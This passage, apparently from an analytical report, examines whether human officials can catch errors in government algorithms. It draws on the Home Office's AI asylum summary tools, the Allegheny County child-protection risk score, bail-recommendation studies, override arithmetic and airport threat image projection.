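The Home Office made the search tool available to all asylum caseworkers from July 2025 and introduced the summarisation tool nationally in April 2026. That month, an MP asked about the tools' error rates, and the minister, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%. When asked how the department made sure that caseworkers did not receive inaccurate or incomplete summaries, Norris answered that they could not use the tool to decide a claim and had to read all the evidence.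 Norris also mentioned quality checks on interviews and decisions, and an inbox for reporting errors in the search tool, with similar arrangements to follow for summaries. Norris did not describe any check that would stop a faulty summary before it reached a caseworker, which the specialists had provided in the pilot.

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists later checked a sample of 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed the first assessment. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or about 15% of the original sample. Open Rights Group estimates that the checks covered 0.3% of the summaries produced in that period. If the specialists chose the sample at random, probably between 11% and 20% of all those summaries would fail both reviews. The Home Office had no comparable checks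 for the search tool and had stopped testing it by August.

Open Rights Group presents these figures as a rise from the pilot's 9%, but the two checks used different standards. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary fails if it is not useful for orientation or scores 2 or below for consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, including whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not make a summary fail. A summary that accurately described a claimant's political activity but omitted the arrest that followed might therefore pass. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The true rate of serious omissions in live use could be higher or lower than either figure.

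The inbox, which received seven reports in four months, is the closest thing to evidence about whether caseworkers notice errors. Illingworth estimates that the Home Office handled about 70,000 cases in that time. If each had a summary and 15% were unfit, caseworkers would have received roughly 10,000 bad summaries. They may have noticed more errors than they reported, since a busy caseworker who spots one may just go back to the transcript. But with so few reports, the Home Office learns very little about the tool's faults from the people who use it every day.

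#### Can caseworkers save time and still read everything?

The ministers' defence depends on caseworkers reading the full transcript, which would give them a chance of catching errors in the summary. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This goes slightly too far, because a good overview can help someone read a long document faster, and some caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But nobody recorded which pages they read, so the pilot cannot show how much of the saving came from reading faster and how much from reading less.

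It is also unclear whether the tools have made the service faster. Electronic Immigration Network reports that Open Rights Group found about 42% fewer initial decisions per month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. That comparison does not separate the effect of the tools from changes in staffing, caseload or other factors.

Three barristers examined the tools' legality in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a February 2026 opinion. They accept that there is no problem if a caseworker uses a summary as an aid and still considers all the source material. If the caseworker relies on the summary instead and it leaves out relevant evidence, the decision may be unlawful because the caseworker did not consider that evidence. The barristers found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to read everything, although Norris said two months later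 that this was required.

The opinion also describes how summaries fail. A language model may invent a fact or give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text. It may misjudge what matters, miss an implied meaning, or misinterpret material from a culture that is poorly represented in its training data. The barristers draw these failures from general research, much of it published in 2024, so they suggest what to check in the Home Office's tool but don't show that it has these faults. Asylum interviews do have many of the features that make such failures more likely. They are long, and a frightened person may only hint at the worst part of the story.

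The barristers argue that the Home Office has a "heightened" Tameside duty because asylum decisions concern such basic rights. They say it should measure how often both tools are inaccurate, assess their effect on the quality of decisions, test for bias, compare them with alternatives such as better-organised policy notes, and keep monitoring all this after launch. No court has ruled on the argument, and the barristers wrote for a client that campaigns against the tools. The Home Office has since done part of what they asked by sampling the summaries, but it has much less evidence on the search tool. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it was too small to test for bias in every group.

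Caseworkers may know more about the Home Office's asylum tools than the public does. Open Rights Group says official replies conflict about what training caseworkers receive, and that the Home Office has refused to publish the instructions given to the summarisation model. The department earlier declined to identify the training data because it belonged to the companies that made the models. The borders inspectorate, which found last year that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied", may inspect the tools again, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

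Claimants could supply some of the missing knowledge, since they know what they said and why it matters. The Home Office does not tell them that it has used AI or show them the summary. It reasons that the summary is only an aid and does not replace the transcript. The barristers argue that fairness requires disclosure. Disclosure would also let claimants point out omissions that caseworkers cannot easily find themselves.

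### Do explanations supply this knowledge?

Many systems explain each output. The rent system might state that it flagged the laundry worker because her declared income was below the payroll figure. This helps the official find the disputed amount, but it does not show how the system performs in general, including that it ignores letters, that most of its flags for people with irregular pay are wrong, and that it mishandles back pay.

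An explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients, with or without a machine's recommendation and with several kinds of explanation. Recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' overall accuracy, measured against the choices of an expert panel. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, the clinicians were less accurate than they were without a recommendation.

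A larger experiment two years later also found that explanations were a weak defence against flawed AI advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, had 457 American clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI. A deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When images showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the improvement was small enough to be chance. Unlike in the earlier study, the explanations did no harm.

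Some explanations do help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI's help. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the answer easier to check. A maze has an obvious right answer, unlike an asylum claim, and none of these three experiments involved government officials. Still, the result suggests that a useful explanation would take an official quickly to the evidence.

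For the asylum tool, that would mean linking every sentence of the summary to a passage in the transcript. A caseworker could then check in seconds whether the claimant said that the police had detained them twice. Links would not reveal a third detention that the summary had left out. The barristers suggest using a tool that indexes the transcript instead of rewriting it, for instance by listing the paragraphs that mention torture. An index can miss a paragraph too, but caseworkers who use it read the claimant's own words and may come across what it missed.

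### Training on known failures

General training in AI does not provide this knowledge either. From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were AI-literate. The Digital Omnibus amended that article in 2026, after the Commission had proposed that it and member states should instead have a duty to encourage such training. Article 26, once it applies, will still require the overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training. But an official could pass a good course on language models and learn that they sometimes invent facts, without learning that the rent system miscounts back pay.

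Official guidance has a similar limit. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to human oversight as part of a set on the Act's requirements. The guide is written for every high-risk system, so it can include general advice to train officials on a system's limitations but can't list the limitations of a particular system. Officials can learn those only from someone who has tested it.

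Training on known failures would use real mistakes. The rent office could give new officials twenty old files, including several that the system got wrong, and ask them to find the faults before showing them the answers. The Home Office could do the same with summaries its specialists rejected. It would also need to include good summaries, or officials might learn to distrust all of them.

An old experiment in simulated process control gives this approach some support. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with a system that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the system fail during training later checked more of the evidence behind its diagnoses, though still not everything they should have. Seeing the system fail had more effect than being told it could, which is a reason to prefer the old files to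 a slide about automation bias.

Many asylum caseworkers also leave before they can learn from experience how a system tends to perform. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the borders inspectorate found 882 had left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after only about 11 months in the job. The inspectorate also criticised compressed training programmes. With turnover that high, the Home Office would have to write down what experienced caseworkers learn about the tools and teach it to each new group, but seven messages in an inbox give it very little material.

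## Recognising a wrong output in a single case

An official can have the authority to override a system, know its weaknesses well and still override the wrong cases. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 outputs from the rent office's system are wrong. An official who catches 60% of the wrong outputs corrects 30 errors and misses 20. If the official also changes 4% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 38 new errors. The office ends up with 58 errors, eight more than if nobody had checked. If the official changes only 2% of the correct outputs, that adds 19 errors and the total falls to 39.

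The official who leaves 58 errors finds most of the system's mistakes and accepts 96% of its correct outputs. But there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so changing even a small share of the correct ones adds many errors.

### How accurate the official has to be

Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the official catches, and $f$ the share of correct outputs that the official overrides. Overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. The right overrides make up a share $ec$ of all outputs and the false alarms a share $(1-e)f$, so the first must be larger than the second, which means

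$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

With 50 wrong outputs in 1,000, the right-hand side is 19, so the official must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. This condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves. The table shows this for an official who catches 60% of errors however accurate the system is.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors caught | Highest false-alarm rate at which overriding does no harm |
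|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 15% |
| 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

An official with a 2% false-alarm rate is useful when 50 outputs are wrong. If a better system made only 10 errors, the same official would raise the total to about 24. In practice, the official would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, because those that remain in a good system tend to be hard to see.

The formula weights all errors equally, but an authority may consider some worse than others. Suppose all 50 of the system's errors are wrong refusals, all the false alarms lead to wrong grants, and the office counts a wrong refusal as two errors and a wrong grant as one. The system alone then has a weighted total of 100. The official with the 4% false-alarm rate leaves 20 wrong refusals and adds 38 wrong grants, which brings the total to 78, so the overrides are worth having under this weighting.

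### A faulty score in Allegheny County

The best field evidence that officials can spot wrong outputs comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there either "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect, which sends a social worker to investigate the family, or screen it out. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score to help them decide. It later disclosed that a technical fault had been producing wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study what the workers did with those scores.

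Two statistical models produce the score from public records, including past contact with child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services. For each child, one model estimates the probability that the authorities will remove the child from home, and the other estimates the probability of another call to the hotline. The tool converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the call. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker can still screen the call out with a supervisor's approval.

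The fault was mainly in the live database queries, which wrongly returned zero for some of the models' inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score each call should have had and compared it with the score shown to the worker. The two scores were usually equal or close, but for some calls they differed by a lot. The study covers 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017. It excludes calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because workers had no decision to make about them.

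Workers paid attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but their choice of calls changed. Among calls that the recalculated score placed in the mandatory group, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also departed from the score more often when it was wrong. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that should have been mandatory at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They screened in 66% of all calls that the tool labelled mandatory, but 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

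The social workers who visited the families tended to confirm these choices. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

The workers were much better at noticing a score that was too low than one that was too high. They investigated more than half of the families whom the tool had wrongly put in the mandatory group, and below the highest scores they treated overestimated calls much like correctly scored ones. These errors matter because an investigation can itself distress a family.

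Workers departed from 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels and from up to 34% of the correct ones. Departing from a correct label may still be the right decision, because the score estimates only one kind of risk and workers are also supposed to consider the allegation itself, any recent investigation and the county's resources. Nobody visited the families in those calls, so the study cannot establish how often it was right. If every departure from a correct label were a false alarm, the override formula would imply that workers' overrides do harm unless about four labels in ten are wrong.

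The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the models would have produced with the right inputs. The models also make mistakes when the inputs are right, and the study does not test whether workers caught those. Workers corrected many individual results but apparently did not realise that the tool was faulty, which would have required comparing many cases.

### Did independent records make the difference?

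De-Arteaga and colleagues think a key reason for the good result was that workers could still open the county's records themselves. The pattern of errors fits this explanation. When a query wrongly returned zero for a family's history with child welfare, the history was still in the file, and a worker who looked would see that the score was too low.

Two other explanations also fit. The workers had listened to the call, and a caller's account of an injured or hungry child may have persuaded them regardless of what the records contained. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a family without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the possibility that workers who start after a tool arrives would do worse. Nobody varied access to the records, so the study can't separate these explanations. A county could test them on closed cases by giving some workers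 the full records and others only the call and the score.

An official needs access to other evidence, because they cannot correct an error if everything they can see repeats it. That evidence also has to be independent of the output, and people are bad at judging whether it is. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists treated their own information and an AI's prediction as statistically independent, when both partly reflected the same facts. The rent official could make the same mistake when checking the laundry worker's flag against the payroll record. The large payment in that record caused the flag, so treating it as confirmation would count the same evidence twice, and only the employer's letter provides new evidence.

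### Do people defer more to a machine than to a person?

The Allegheny study has no comparison with human advice, so it can't show whether workers would have treated a colleague's estimate differently. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that made that comparison. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for expected future performance. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. Both groups were told that the scores were 95% accurate.

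The researchers deliberately made the evidence conflict. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation and often had the best, so a participant who let that teacher go had followed the score despite the other evidence.

| Participants | Followed the score from an algorithm | Followed the score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
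| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the first two experiments, the source of the advice made no detectable difference. The civil servants were less likely to follow advice from the algorithm than from the consultants, possibly because the childcare benefits scandal was recent. The Dutch government had resigned over it in January 2021, after the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of an algorithm that used nationality to select people for checks. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of government algorithms. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the two sources could have been due to chance.

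These results are good evidence that officials don't automatically follow every computer output, but weaker evidence that they would catch errors at work. The contrary evidence was in the same small table as the score, so nobody had to search for it, and each participant made one decision with no queue and no supervisor. It is also unclear whether following the score was a mistake, because if it really was 95% accurate, the participants who trusted the personnel officer may have let the wrong teacher go.

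A more recent experiment used outputs that were certainly wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with an existing mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw one with only one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and half that an AI system had, and asked everyone what mark the exercise should get.

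When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it were about 1.4 points from the correct mark on average, compared with about 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this gap from the correct mark by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

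The label may matter less than the mark itself. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points out. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, the average teacher left almost half of the error in place, even though the same page listed the right and wrong answers. For lenient marks, almost two-thirds of the error remained.

This may also explain why the Dutch and Greek results differ. A school board member can only keep a teacher or let her go, so a slight influence from the score usually won't change the decision. A teacher choosing a number can move part of the way towards the system's number, so even a small influence is visible. Officials make both kinds of decision. The rent official grants or refuses a claim but also estimates an income, and that estimate can move towards the system's figure without anyone noticing.

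The asymmetry would be a concern in a benefits office, where harsh errors are wrongful flags and refusals. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou's explanation that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this is mixed. Goulas and colleagues found a statistical link between perceived ability and leaving harsh marks in place, but teachers in both groups rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

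Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology seemed more likely to leave a harsh AI mark unchanged, although the differences between groups are uncertain. An authority should not assume that its most technically confident staff will make the best overseers.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

An official who resists a system in general may still follow it when its output fits what they already believe about the person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It can do harm even if the overall override rate looks acceptable. For example, an official who catches 80% of the wrong flags on claimants with Dutch names and 40% of those on claimants with Moroccan names could average 60%, but the second group would get less protection from the review.

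Their second experiment tested for it by changing the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% let her go when she had a typically Dutch surname and 12.3% when she was called El Amrani, a common Moroccan-Dutch name. The difference is statistically significant only on a test that looks for an effect in the predicted direction. It also came mostly from participants who believed that consultants had produced the score. Among them, the share rose from 6.2% to 12.9%, compared with 10.6% to 11.6% among those who believed an algorithm had produced it. The sample was too small to establish that the two sources really differ, but the experiment is weak evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

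Among the civil servants the pattern was reversed: 8.3% let the teacher go when she had a Dutch name and 5.0% when she had the Moroccan one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible reason is that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. They also acknowledge that officials may have given the answer they thought respectable, especially because the survey panel was linked to the government. If the scandal did make officials more alert, nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

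Studies of American courts point more clearly towards selective adherence. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), several found that judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about White defendants with the same risk score. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' responses to high scores worsened racial disparities or varied with neighbourhood poverty.

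#### Can people correct a discriminatory system?

In the hiring and lending experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals followed fair and discriminatory recommendations equally often (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 Italians and Germans do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained AI models to predict from a person's characteristics how well that person would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models used neither gender nor nationality.

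Next, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, hiring the one they expected to do more sums or lending to the one they expected to repay more. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

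The warning made little difference, and participants followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This weak influence still changed who got hired and who got a loan. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI.

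A low agreement rate therefore doesn't mean that people have corrected a system's bias. Bias is hard to see in a single pair of applicants, because the man it favours may well be the better one. These participants made only 12 choices and received no feedback on them. In follow-up interviews, some asked for guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

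Most participants would have earned more if they had followed either AI every time. Instead, those with an AI earned no more than those without one, so their overrides cancelled out its benefit. The participants came from the private sector and played for a few euros, so the exact figures may not apply to officials.

### When overrides make decisions worse

Judges' bail decisions are a harder test because they are real and their results are recorded. In a large city on the US East Coast, an algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Judges override 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

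A judge can reduce new offences by detaining more people, without predicting any better who will offend. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Some of those 80 were in jail, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing results from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

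By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The other 10% beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues and overrode it about as often, for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. They differed in how they used information outside that data. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while the others attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious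 violent offence while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the evidence on how the better judges differ suggestive, because the study covers only 62 judges.

The judges' working conditions made errors hard to find. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges seldom asked the defendant anything. An Allegheny call worker, by contrast, had a caller on the line and a database to search. This may explain some of the difference between the two studies, although they also measured different things.

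#### A trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the bail study. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the recommendation of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, before deciding whether to require cash bail. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with the tool by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly improve the decisions. Following the tool every time would have been worse than having the judge decide without it, because it would have imposed bail on more people who would not have committed a new offence. An older language model, Llama 3, also did worse than the judge.

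The two studies can both be right. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which were often harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the algorithm ranked defendants better. An algorithm can rank people well by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them. Similarly, an official in the rent office might be worse than the system at telling which of two claims is more suspicious, but still be right that the office flags far too many. Fixing that requires changing the threshold, which one official can't do by overriding flags one at a time.

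Judges also agree with recommendations because of the consequences for themselves, which have little to do with whether the output is right. Albright found that recommendations of leniency made judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases, and suggests that this is because the recommendation protects a judge from blame if the decision goes wrong. Public pressure can also push judges towards detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they faced re-election. Rates of missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed.

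#### Evidence from outside the courts

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* concluded from the experiments available in 2021 that algorithmic advice could improve people's predictions, but that people were typically wrong about when to depart from it. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The override formula predicts roughly this pattern, because a more accurate system gives a person fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to override by mistake.

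Those experiments mostly used systems that are now several years old, but newer work has not reversed the finding. In the radiology experiment, AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, as well as counting evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless such mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case to either the AI or a person alone, rather than to a person with AI assistance.

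A public authority may not have that choice, because the law may require a human decision. But it could follow the other half of the advice and focus on the information officials receive. If the software can't read the employer's letter, putting the letter at the top of the file may help more than displaying the fraud score more clearly.

### Deciding before seeing the output

If officials recorded a provisional decision before seeing the output, the office would have evidence of whether they exercise judgment, and it might help them catch errors. The rent official would see the flag only after recording a decision and a short reason. If the flag agreed with the decision, the official could confirm it. If it disagreed, the official would look at the case again and record why they changed or kept their decision.

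The argument for having officials decide before they see the output is that seeing it influences them, as the Greek teachers' marks suggest. The EDPS describes a similar effect in a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. Seeing an output early may also make people work less. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Officials who have to commit to a decision first can't use the prediction to save effort.

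This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies compared deciding before seeing the AI's advice with deciding after. Two earlier experiments did. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including making them decide first. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people liked them less. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

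The veterinary result is a problem for the proposal, because people can become attached to their first answer just as they can to a machine's. Suppose that deciding first raises the rent official's catch rate from 60% to 70% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%. The official now misses 15 of the 50 errors and creates 38 new ones. The total number of errors rises from 39 to 53, even though the official catches more of the system's mistakes. Deciding first is most likely to help where the system is often wrong, where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, or where the official has evidence that the system lacks.

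A warning is easier to provide, but there is less reason to expect it to work. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could be wrong said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not been told. However, the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and it is easier to notice that a system makes errors than to identify which outputs are wrong.

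Deciding first also doesn't suit every system. An asylum caseworker who had to reach a view before opening the interview summary would lose most of the summary's benefit. And if the rent office sends officials only flagged claims, they know the output before they open the file. The office could mix in some unflagged claims without telling officials which are which, but officials would then have to read claims that the system would otherwise have granted without them.

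## Monitoring a system over time

An official who corrects a wrong output helps one claimant, but if a fault in the system caused the error, other claimants will keep getting wrong outputs until somebody finds the fault. Call workers in Allegheny County corrected many of their tool's faulty scores, apparently without realising that the tool had gone wrong.

### Single errors and faulty patterns

An official reviewing one case can spot an odd output, such as a fraud flag on a claimant whose payslips match her declared income. Other anomalies are patterns across many outputs, each of which may look reasonable by itself.

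One such pattern is drift, in which a system becomes less accurate because its cases no longer resemble those it was built on. The rent system might drift if local employers switched from monthly to weekly pay. AI is also changing what authorities receive. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases of AI-driven surges in submissions across 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. The study covers demand on services, not the accuracy of the systems that process the submissions. But a system that learned to sort claims by complexity when people wrote their own could easily misjudge the longer claims that AI assistants write.

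A broken data feed causes a more sudden failure. If the payroll service renamed a field, the rent system might read every wage as zero, find no undeclared income and stop flagging anyone. Officials would notice only that they had fewer cases to review.

Errors can also be concentrated in one group of claimants, which makes them especially hard for an individual official to notice. Suppose the rent office has 80 officials who each decide 100 claims a month. 2% of claimants work for employers that use the same payroll company, and a fault makes 30% of the outputs about those claimants wrong. The fault then produces 48 wrong outputs a month. Each official sees about two claims from the group each month, and one of the wrong outputs about every seven weeks. By the time the second one arrives, the official has decided well over a hundred other claims and has little reason to connect the two.

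Managers who look only at totals may not notice either. The fault adds errors in 2% × 30% = 0.6% of all cases. If the office checks a random sample of 100 cases, the probability that the sample contains no such error is

$$(1 - 0.006)^{100} \approx 0.55$$

The check therefore misses the fault completely more than half the time. The office would need a random sample of about 500 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors, and one error would not reveal a pattern. But a sample of 30 cases from the affected group would include about nine errors.

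However, someone has to suspect the group first. Nobody would think of sampling by payroll company without a reason, so the office needs to make routine comparisons across many characteristics to find which groups to examine.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a similar problem in automated industrial processes. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators usually have to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

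Automation makes both tasks harder. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when something goes wrong and the process needs unusual skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The rent office could have the same problem if new officials never assessed an income without seeing a flag.

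Bainbridge argued from experiments on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, but then someone must notice when an alarm fails. Having operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

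Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in asking people to check a system that their employer installed because it does the job better than they can. A person cannot verify in real time that a computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That description is about right for 8,000 rent claims a month, but too pessimistic for a single claim, because an official can spend an hour recalculating one income from the payslips.

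Automatic controls can also hide a failure by compensating for it until the failure is out of control, so Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Conscientious officials can hide a fault in the same way. If they correct every back-pay error they notice without reporting it, the number of refusals stays near normal and managers see no problem, while claimants whose officials miss the error are wrongly refused.

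### Attention to rare errors

The half-hour limit comes from experiments in which people watched for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening is different because an image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A claim file does too. But people miss rare targets even when they can take their time. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% or fewer of images. People who rarely find a target tend to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one.

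Tiredness adds to the problem. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of working airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The rate fell by only 2% at first, but then fell faster.

Large errors do not necessarily stand out. In an experiment in *Putting a human in the loop*, people could adjust an algorithm's predictions of how well others had performed. They adjusted 64% of the predictions with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest, and the adjustments they made to the latter were smaller. Nothing on the screen would have shown them which errors were large. Relying on a system may also make people worse at detecting errors over time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from the author's own research that people who had come to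 rely on a system were less able to detect even obvious errors when it later went wrong.

### Fictional threats at the airport

Bombs are so rare in baggage that screeners could go their whole careers without seeing one. Many airports therefore use Threat Image Projection (TIP), which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that TIP usually does this to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was inserted. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag. The system records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

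Buser and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how well screeners find real prohibited items. They compared scores from about 1.2 million fictional threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real items through in their bags. Screeners who found more of the fictional threats also found more of the real items, but the scores overstated how many real items they would find. An airport needs to show each screener about 100 fictional threats for a rough comparison, and over 200 on average if a poor score has consequences for the screener.

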